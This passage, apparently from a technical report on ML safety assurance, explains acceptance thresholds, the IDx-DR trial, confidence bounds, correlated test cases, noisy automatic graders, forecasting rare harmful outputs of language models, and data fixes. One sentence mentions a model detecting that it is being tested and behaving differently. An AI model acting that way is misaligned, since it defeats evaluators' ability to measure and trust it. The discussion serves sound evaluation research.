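If only missed signs counted, the component could confirm a sign after a single detection, and a network that missed the sign in almost half of all images would be acceptable. But pilots would soon ignore the component because of its false alarms.

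The assumption that images are independent is a bigger problem. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so misses will tend to cluster, as SMIRK's did. In the extreme case, a network would either detect a sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 per image would then miss one sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai replies that he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. This answers the objection only if engineers also verify the original limit of one failure in 5,000. A recall of 0.9 on separate images is not enough. Showing that a component fails so rarely requires a great many recorded approaches.

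### As low as reasonably practicable

A team that has met a fixed limit has no reason to improve the model further, even if the next improvement would take very little effort. For instance, SMIRK's miss rate for the construction worker was within the limit, so the developers were not required to add a figure in work clothes to the training data, although this is easy to do in a simulator.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The burden of proof is on the employer. Under this principle, SMIRK's developers would have to add the work clothes or show why they shouldn't.

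The principle is harder to apply to training than to guard rails. An engineer can estimate what a guard rail will prevent, but a team often can't tell what effect another 10,000 images will have until it has collected them and retrained the model. The team can also always try another round of training, so the principle gives no clear stopping point. By itself, it also sets no threshold, so a very dangerous component could pass if every improvement were expensive enough.

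British regulators combine a duty to keep reducing risk with fixed limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is normally intolerable, whatever it costs to reduce, and that a risk below one in a million needs little further work. The duty applies between these limits. A development team can similarly set an acceptance threshold and list the improvements it considered, with their estimated cost and effect.

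### What each kind of mistake costs

Many components produce a probability, such as a 7% chance that a patient has retinopathy, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. This decision threshold, which is different from an acceptance threshold, determines how many false alarms and misses the component produces.

Let p be the probability that the harm is present, C_fp the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a miss (a false negative). Count only the extra cost of being wrong:

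- If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp.
- If it doesn't act, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_fn.

Acting is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, and rearranging this gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Suppose an unnecessary visit to a specialist costs 100 euros, and a missed case costs 1,900 euros in later treatment and lost sight. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 1,900), or 5%. Among 100 patients who each have an 8% chance of disease, referring everyone leads to 92 unnecessary visits, which cost 9,200 euros. Referring no one leads to 8 missed cases, which cost 15,200 euros. If the chance is 3%, referring everyone costs 9,700 euros and referring no one costs 5,700 euros.

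The rule works only if the probabilities are right, meaning that about 8% of the patients to whom the model assigns 8% really have the disease. It also assumes that there are just two options. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and get closer, which may let it recognise the object. Slowing down for nothing does much less harm than emergency braking for nothing, so the car should slow down at a much lower probability.

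The harm from a missed case can depend on whether a later check catches it. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the DAIRET algorithm detected only 59.5% of patients with any retinopathy. The study notes that mild retinopathy does not threaten sight immediately and that these patients stay in yearly screening, which can catch the disease if it progresses. But the study did not measure what happened to them, and the argument is much weaker where most patients don't come back every year.

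Any decision threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A clinic that refers patients whose estimated risk is above 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one has stated that ratio. Many people object to putting a price on sight or life, but refusing to do so doesn't avoid the comparison, and writing the ratio down at least allows others to disagree with it.

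### The people who bear the risk

Calculations like these leave out who bears the risk. A car buyer gets the convenience of automatic braking, but the system may fail to detect a pedestrian who never chose it. This is a strong reason to consult the people affected. They may also know things that engineers don't. Hawkins and colleagues accept both users' personal experience and an understanding of the law and ethics of the setting as grounds for a risk criterion.

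People are poor judges of very small probabilities, and their answers depend on the wording of the question. Customers are also easier to consult than other people at risk, such as pedestrians. A sensible approach is to ask people how bad each outcome would be and use tests to measure how often it happens. For example, patients can say whether catching a disease early is worth a week of worry over a false alarm, while tests measure the false-alarm rate.

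### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. It uses four photographs, two of each eye, and reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Its makers discussed the performance thresholds it had to meet with the FDA and fixed them before the trial.

From January to July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, at 10 primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and three readers at a specialist centre graded those pictures without seeing the system's results. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the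 software beforehand and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final.

The trial's targets were a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, but to succeed it only had to show statistically that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The planners calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease and 682 without. When too few patients with the disease were enrolling, they recruited people with high blood sugar, as the protocol allowed, and adjusted the specificity for this.

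In the end, 819 patients had usable results. The system flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical adjustments, the results were:

| | Had to exceed | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets. The specificity result supports this well, because the whole interval is above the 82.5% target. Measured sensitivity was above the 85% target, but its interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity somewhat below the target. The trial did rule out a sensitivity of 75%, as it was required to.

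Forty of the patients without usable results had no complete grading from the specialist centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the system had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. That is below the target, but its interval (76.7% to 84.2%) is above 75%.

Because the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% were fixed beforehand, nobody could lower them after seeing the results. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the figures to the FDA's requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. They do not derive either figure from the harm a missed case causes.

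### After the authorisation

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, in April 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker accepts contractual liability for its diagnoses and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. American doctors have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

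A rival manufacturer has since set different thresholds for the same task. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested their company's system, AEYE-DS, against goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the first of three studies, it reached 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and both confidence intervals were entirely above the goals.

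A system that only just met IDx-DR's targets would miss fewer patients than one that only just met AEYE-DS's goals, but it would raise more false alarms. In the AEYE-DS study, about 12% of patients had the disease. At that rate, IDx-DR's targets are the better choice only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. In the IDx-DR trial, where about 24% had it, a factor of five would be enough. A study of screening in China, cited in *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026), similarly found that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most cost-effective, partly because the best balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common the disease is.

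A threshold also means little unless the reference standard is specified. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the same patients by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other, so the planners' choice of disease definition would have determined whether it met an 85% target.

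The conditions of use matter just as much. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. In the American trial, where operators could retake poor photographs and widen pupils with eye drops if necessary, 96% of patients received a result. The German team allowed neither, to imitate a busy practice with no ophthalmologist present, and only 63% of their patients received a result.

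Among patients who got a result and were also examined by an ophthalmologist, the system rated the disease as too severe in 41.0% of cases and too mild in 4.8%. These figures aren't comparable with the trial's specificity, because the German study used four grades of severity instead of a yes-or-no answer. The missing results are the bigger problem for anyone relying on the trial. Chen and Chen warn that measuring accuracy only on usable images can make a screening programme look better than it is, and unusable images are especially common among older patients and people with cataracts. A clinic therefore needs a minimum for the share of patients who get a result, as well as for sensitivity and specificity.

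### What the rules require

The EU AI Act imposes its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Under Article 9, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must also reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to state the accuracy level in the instructions for use.

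The Act forbids providers from choosing a threshold after seeing the test results, but it sets no figures. It also doesn't specify whether only the measured value has to be above the threshold or the whole confidence interval does. With a threshold of 85%, IDx-DR's sensitivity would have passed under the first rule and failed under the second. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail.

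These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Car makers have more specific guidance. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without one, such as a pedestrian detector missing somebody while working as designed. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains, then set validation targets, which are measurable values for checking whether the vehicle meets those criteria. They may base the criteria on several of the principles above, including comparison with existing vehicles and reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

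Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that a draft of ISO 21448 covered tests of whole vehicles but not software development. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification published in December 2024, extends the approach to cover AI components. Under it, engineers derive a model's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. Neither document specifies a detection rate, so two manufacturers can follow both and still set different limits for their pedestrian detectors, provided that each can trace its limit back to the risk on the road.

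## Telling from a test whether a threshold is met

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to reach the 93% accuracy in Hawkins and colleagues' example, and it gets 470 of 500 test images right, which is 94%. The test images are a sample of the images the detector will process in service, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. A detector with a true accuracy of 92%, which is below the threshold, would still score 94% or better on about one such test in 18.

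One wrong fare proves that a ticket machine has a fault. But ETSI notes that a single unexpected result from a learned component doesn't necessarily indicate a failure. It advises testers to estimate how often such results occur and compare that rate with the metric. Testers therefore have to work out how far the true accuracy could plausibly be from the measured accuracy.

### The lower confidence bound

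If a component gets a share p of n test cases right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error (SE) is roughly how much the score typically varies from one sample of n cases to another. When n is large, the scores follow a normal curve, and about 5% of them are more than 1.645 standard errors above the true value. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is therefore p − 1.645 × SE, where p is the measured score. If a team repeated the test many times with new cases, the bound would be below the true accuracy in about 95% of the tests.

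| Correct answers | Score | Standard error | Lower bound | Shows at least 93%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 of 500 | 94% | 1.06 points | 92.3% | No |
| 1,880 of 2,000 | 94% | 0.53 points | 93.1% | Yes |

Quadrupling the number of images halves the standard error. The smaller test has too few images to show whether the detector is worse than 93%.

The criterion should also specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like those in the IDx-DR trial, leaves 2.5% on each side and extends 1.96 standard errors either way from the score. For a score of 1,880 out of 2,000, the lower end of the interval is 92.96%, so the same detector would narrowly fail.

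A good component can easily fail a small test. With a true accuracy of 94%, the detector would pass a 500-image test only about a quarter of the time and a 2,000-image test about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 3,600 images. A detector with a true accuracy of 96% would pass the 500-image test more than 90% of the time, so improving the model can take less work than enlarging the test.

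The formula is an approximation that gets worse as tests get smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests of each at four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Small tests are common for language models because expert questions are expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

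Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error as if the true value were at the bound. With 474 of 500 correct, the simple lower bound is 93.2% and the Wilson bound is 92.9%, so the choice of interval would decide whether a model meets a 93% threshold.

### The rule of three

The simple formula fails when a component makes no mistakes on the test. The standard error is then zero, so the lower bound is 100% even if the test had only 20 cases.

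A direct calculation works better. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f. So n is about 3/f, and after n cases without a failure the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

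A team can also allow some failures if it runs a longer test. This table gives the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%, and the chance that a component better than the limit will pass:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
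| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | 99.9% |

The team has to choose the row before the test, because adding cases after each failure would give the component several attempts at passing.

Pai's taxiing component is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000, so engineers would need about 15,000 recorded approaches without a miss. A limit that applies to a slice needs 3,000 cases from that slice. If the slice makes up 0.5% of ordinary data, a random sample would need about 600,000 cases to include that many. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination would take about 300 failure-free images of each, or about five million in total.

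### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

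A test with no failures is the most favourable case. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which car makers sometimes use for vehicle parts, would cut the failure-free distance to about 64 million miles, but cars exactly as dangerous as the limit would then pass half the time.

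Testers can shorten the test by counting more frequent events. For reported injuries, the required failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles. Waymo (2023) reported that over more than 7 million miles, its driverless taxis had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. At the 2013 national rates, driving that distance would result in about five reported injuries and fewer than 0.1 deaths, so it can support a claim about injuries but hardly any about deaths.

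Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on a fair human baseline. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, notes that makers of automated cars report crashes under a different standard from the one used in police databases. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

Real mileage has grown since then. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, puts Waymo's driverless mileage for 2024 at 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. The total is about a seventh of 275 million. But the cars drove these miles in service, so the figures could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow the cars on the roads.

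Simulation and tests of chosen scenarios can provide evidence earlier. Suppose nearly all fatal failures happen in conditions that make up 1% of driving. Testers who drive only in those conditions need about 2.75 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. But the testers have to know which conditions are dangerous and how common those conditions are, and a simulator has to reproduce whatever makes them dangerous. Kalra and Paddock think some uncertainty will remain even with such methods, and they suggest limited pilot projects and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

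The calculation applies to one fixed version of the software. If developers retrain the model after 200 million miles, they can't simply add the next 75 million to the total, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. They need a separate reason to believe that the earlier results still hold.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that concentrations of risk matter as well as the overall death rate, and mentions the transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians.

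### Correlated cases

Both the standard error and the rule of three assume that cases are independent, but successive video frames are not, as SMIRK's clustered misses showed. Suppose the 2,000 images in the earlier example come from 200 encounters with pedestrians, ten frames from each. If the detector gets all ten frames right or all ten wrong in every encounter, the test contains only 200 independent results, and the lower bound falls from 93.1% to 91.2%.

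Most real data are between these extremes. If every encounter has m frames and the correlation between results within an encounter is r, n images are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 images are equivalent to about 364 independent ones. The bound is then 92.0%, and the detector fails in either case.

Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between answers in the same group to the usual formula. He applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three public tests:

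| Test | What the questions share | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | The same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage makes the standard error about three times the usual one, so the questions provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. This clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, intervals based on it also missed the true value too often. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

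What counts as a group depends on the claim. SMIRK's verification set had 208,884 images, which is plenty for estimating how often the component misses the three human figures that appear in the set, but for a claim about people in general it is closer to a sample of three.

Asking a language model the same question several times has a similar limit. Miller separates the variation in a score into the part that comes from the choice of questions and the part that comes from the model's varying answers, and repeated answers reduce only the second. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A second answer to every question then reduces the variance of the score by a third, and further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. He advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls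 how random its answers are) just to make the score steadier, because that changes the behaviour under test.

Correlation helps when a team compares an old model with a new one. If both answer the same questions, the team can calculate the difference in score on each question, which cancels much of the variation from easy and hard questions. For instance, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a variance for the difference that is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

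### Tests that don't match service

A confidence bound applies only to the mix of cases the test sample came from. Suppose a detector gets 98% of daytime images and 90% of night images right. A test with equal numbers of each gives 94%, but if 70% of the images in service are taken at night, the detector's accuracy there will be 92.4%. Testing more images in the same proportions would only tighten the bound around the wrong figure. If the team knows the real proportions, it can correct the score by using them to weight the daytime and night results.

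A test must include enough cases from small groups as well as give those groups the right weight. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure; 93.6% of its training data came from men. A test of 2,000 patients with the same mix would include only 128 women. Even if the model were correct for 94% of them, the lower bound on its accuracy for women would be about 90%.

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues recommend statistical tests that compare the training and test data with data from the place of use. They also want assessors to check how developers divided the data, looking for bias in time and place. For example, if developers shuffle video frames before dividing them, frames from the same drive will end up in both the training and test data, and the test score will be too high.

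Even if the test sample matches ordinary use, the bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses to make the model fail, or a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Wrong labels

In the retinal study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, better labels alone cut the measured errors by 30%. If the same happened to a model with a measured error rate of 6%, the rate would fall to 4.2% without any change to the model. Adding cases with equally poor labels wouldn't have revealed this.

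Label accuracy matters most when the limit is strict. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong. A perfect component will appear to fail about three times in a 3,000-case test, and if the test allows no failures, it has only a 5% chance of passing.

Developers often recheck a test label only when the model disagrees with it. Each correction then turns an apparent failure into a success, while cases where the model and the label agree but are both wrong go unnoticed. Also rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agree would give a fairer estimate of the model's accuracy.

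### Unreliable automatic graders

When a language model grades another model's answers, the team can correct for the grader's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a method that uses a small set of answers graded by people and a large set graded by the model:

1. Run the automatic grader on the human-graded answers. Estimate the share of bad answers it flags (T) and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (F).
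2. Convert the limit on the true failure rate, L, into the flagged share to expect at that limit, F + (T − F) × L.
3. Subtract a margin for chance variation in the large set and for the uncertainty about T and F.
4. Accept the model only if the grader flags a smaller share of the large set than the result.

The earlier grader catches 90% of rule violations and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the limit on violations is 1%, a model exactly at the limit would have an expected 2.88% of its answers flagged. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers, and people have marked another 1,000, of which 10 break the rule. Under the formula, a model then passes only if the flagged share is below about 2.1%. Even a model that never broke the rule would have about 2% of its answers flagged, so only an almost perfect model has a reasonable chance of passing. The team would do better to ignore the grader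 and use only the 1,000 human-graded answers, because a model can then pass with up to four violations.

The grader is more useful when the limit is looser. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, 100 human grades and 10,000 automatic ones. With the same grader, a model with a true failure rate of about 21% would have an even chance of passing. With the 100 human grades alone, it could pass with at most 17 failures. They derive the conditions under which the grader helps, and test the method on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. In their comparison, every practical method did worse than one given the grader's exact error rates, so a larger human-graded set can help more than further automatic grades.

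The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets. After retraining, a model may write differently or break the rule in less obvious ways, so the team should have people grade some of the new model's answers before using the old error rates.

### Forecasting rare failures

A language model may answer billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. After 1,000 test requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures per million requests.

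A test can provide more information if testers measure how close each request came to causing a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone asks often enough. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 1,000, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that haven't yet happened:

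1. Draw a sample of requests from the same source as those expected in service.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line to these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
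5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of requests expected in service, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. According to this branch of statistics, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

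They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

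The new method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The simpler method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, and the new method 34%.

The method is too optimistic a third of the time, so it can't replace a 95% confidence bound. It is more useful as a warning, because a high forecast gives developers a reason to fix a model before anyone has seen it fail. The forecast still depends on only ten requests and assumes that users will ask the same kinds of things as the testers. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, such as an ingredient of chlorine gas. That is easier to calculate than whether an answer would help someone make the gas.

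## Finding failures and retraining on better data

A test shows how often a model fails, but the developers still have to work out why. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an image model that fails in bright sunlight. They include no figures, so the numbers used for it here are illustrative.

Suppose the model must decide with at least 93% accuracy whether an image shows a pedestrian. After the developers have corrected the wrong labels they could find, the model makes 400 mistakes on 5,000 internal test images, which is an accuracy of 92%.

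### Sorting the errors

The developers tag every test image with its weather, time of day and location. They have to tag the images the model got right as well as the ones it got wrong, because a condition present in half the images will account for about half the mistakes even if it has no effect on accuracy.

The model made 130 mistakes on the 500 images tagged as taken in bright sunlight, an error rate of 26%. It made 270 mistakes on the other 4,500 images, or 6%. If its error rate in sunlight were also 6%, it would make only 300 mistakes in total and score 94%, so its performance in sunlight is worth improving.

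Several causes could produce this pattern, and each needs a different check:

- The development data may contain too few sunlit images. The developers count them and find 800 among 40,000, or 2%, compared with 10% of the test images.
- The sun may have overexposed the picture. The developers look at the 130 failures and find 30 in which they can't make out the pedestrian either.
- The sunlit images may all come from one town, and the real difficulty may be its streets. The developers compare sunny and cloudy images from the same town, and the difference remains.

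The last check also matters for the repair. If all the new sunlit images showed empty roads, for example, the model could learn that sunshine means no pedestrians. The National Academies report notes that when developers can anticipate a misleading correlation like this, they can design the training data to break it.

The best-supported hypothesis is a shortage of sunlit training images, which could explain about 100 of the mistakes. The developers leave the failed images in the test set because a test loses its value once the model has trained on its cases. They collect 4,000 new sunlit images in several towns for training instead.

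### Slices that look bad by chance

A team that compares 100 slices with the rest of the data at the 5% significance level can expect about five to look worse by chance. It can check a suspicious slice on new images, or see whether mistakes become more common as the suspected condition gets stronger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, automated the second check for object detectors:

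1. A language model proposes conditions that might cause mistakes, such as "bicycle at night". It draws some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of images in the dataset.
2. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition.
3. The program keeps a condition only if the error rate rises with the score.

The program kept "dumpsters that look like trucks". It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. For comparison, three vision researchers had studied the detectors' mistakes and defined 21 failure patterns. The program's 102 slices covered 90% of these patterns, and 74% of the slices matched one. A rival method that combines simple tags produced 3,666 slices, which covered 71% of the patterns, and 36% of those slices matched one. However, the language model that proposed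 the conditions for GH-ESD also judged the matches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no such search can find a weakness that hardly appears in the test data.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) examines the causes of failure more closely, in models that first recognise named concepts in an image and then derive the answer from them. It separates slices where the model misreads a concept from slices where it reads every concept correctly but the combination is rare. The first kind needs more varied images of the concept, and the second needs more images of the combination. The method requires complete and accurate concept labels, so people have to do a lot of work before it can be used.

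### Correcting labels

Wrong labels can damage the model as well as the test score. If annotators overlooked a pedestrian in the glare, the detector learns to treat that pedestrian as background, and training on more images with the same labelling error will reinforce the fault.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, were missing or inaccurate. Drawing a box around a person took 44 seconds of work on average, and getting 11 people to judge whether it contained a pedestrian took another 38. To avoid the drawing, the team tried having a detector propose the boxes. This recovered hundreds of errors with little work, but even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors. Careless checking can also introduce more errors than it removes.

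The order of checking makes a large difference. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a later study of four datasets, compared ways of choosing which detections to review. On KITTI, fewer than 2% of detections without a matching label pointed to a label error, but 57% of those in which the detector was most confident did. Reviewing only these would still find 62% of the errors. Simply ranking detections by the detector's confidence did better overall than three specialised methods on every dataset.

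On KITTI, the new labels lowered the average precision of a detector called YOLOv8-L from 74.7 to 26.7 and raised that of another, Grounding DINO, from 29.2 to 39.4. Average precision combines precision and recall across confidence levels. Many of the added objects were small or in areas that the original annotators had marked as "don't care", so the new test is also more demanding. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings stay largely stable, but on KITTI Grounding DINO overtook YOLOv8-L. The detectors had learned from the original labels, so the comparison measures how labels affect test scores, not how much a detector would gain from retraining on the corrected ones.

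### Collecting more images

Targeted collection, as in the sunlight example, works best when the model lacks examples of a condition that is easy to find. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested this approach with ACDC, a set of driving images, by adding images from one condition at a time to clear-weather training data and then testing the model in every condition. Real images of a condition were the best training data for that condition. With real night images, the model scored 24.5 at night, compared with 21.3 with artificial ones. But the model scored higher in fog with the artificial night images (48.4 against 46.2), so a team can't assume that data for one condition affects only that condition.

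Active learning helps when a team has far more images than it can label. The team runs the current model on the unlabelled images, and people label those with the least confident predictions. If 1% of a large collection shows strong glare, a random sample of 4,000 would include about 40 such images. If the model has low confidence on images with glare, selecting the 4,000 least confident predictions could find hundreds.

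The method depends on the model being unsure where it is wrong. A detector that misses a pedestrian may be confident that the road is empty, and then its most dangerous mistakes never reach the annotators. Adding a random sample, or images where radar and camera disagree, can catch some of these mistakes. The KITTI label check used the opposite rule and reviewed the detector's most confident disagreements with the labels. It shows how much labour a good selection rule can save, but it doesn't measure how much active learning improves a model.

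### Altered and generated images

Augmentation means making extra training images from existing ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray classifier that must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees. Developers can rotate each image in one-degree steps and label each copy with the original's diagnosis. This works because a rotation on the computer is almost the same as a rotation in the clinic.

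Sunlight is harder to imitate, because brightening a picture taken under cloud adds no glare or hard shadows. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and Clausen (2026) dealt with the equivalent problem for darkness by altering the camera's raw data to match the sensor's noise. A person detector performed similarly on the artificial and the real dark images. The researchers used the artificial images to test performance at light levels that the real data hardly covered.

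Image generators can make larger changes. The system in *HG-Lane* (2026) adds snow, fog or darkness to road scenes but keeps the lane markings in place, so the original labels still apply. Training on such images raised a lane detector's F1 score (another combination of precision and recall) by 38.8% in snow, 21.5% at night and 8.6% in normal conditions. The tests also used generated images, so part of the gain may come from the detector's familiarity with the generator's style. *HG-Lane* also reports tests on real datasets, which are a better check.

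*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports that adding generated driving data to real data improved results on its overall test set by 6.4%. The gains were especially clear in extreme weather, and the generated data helped in cases where a standard library of image alterations did little.

Simulated images are most useful when real ones are missing. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), daytime performance depended on having both real and synthetic images. At night, a model trained only on synthetic images did far better than one trained only on real images, which included hardly any night scenes. Simulation is a poor replacement for plentiful real data. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained only on synthetic data did much worse on real images.

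Hawkins and colleagues also describe a dataset in which the simulator supplies a high proportion of the hazardous scenes, and warn that a model may fit the simulator's image artefacts. The model could then learn to recognise simulated images instead of danger. Simulating many harmless scenes too would make that shortcut less useful.

### Giving a slice more weight

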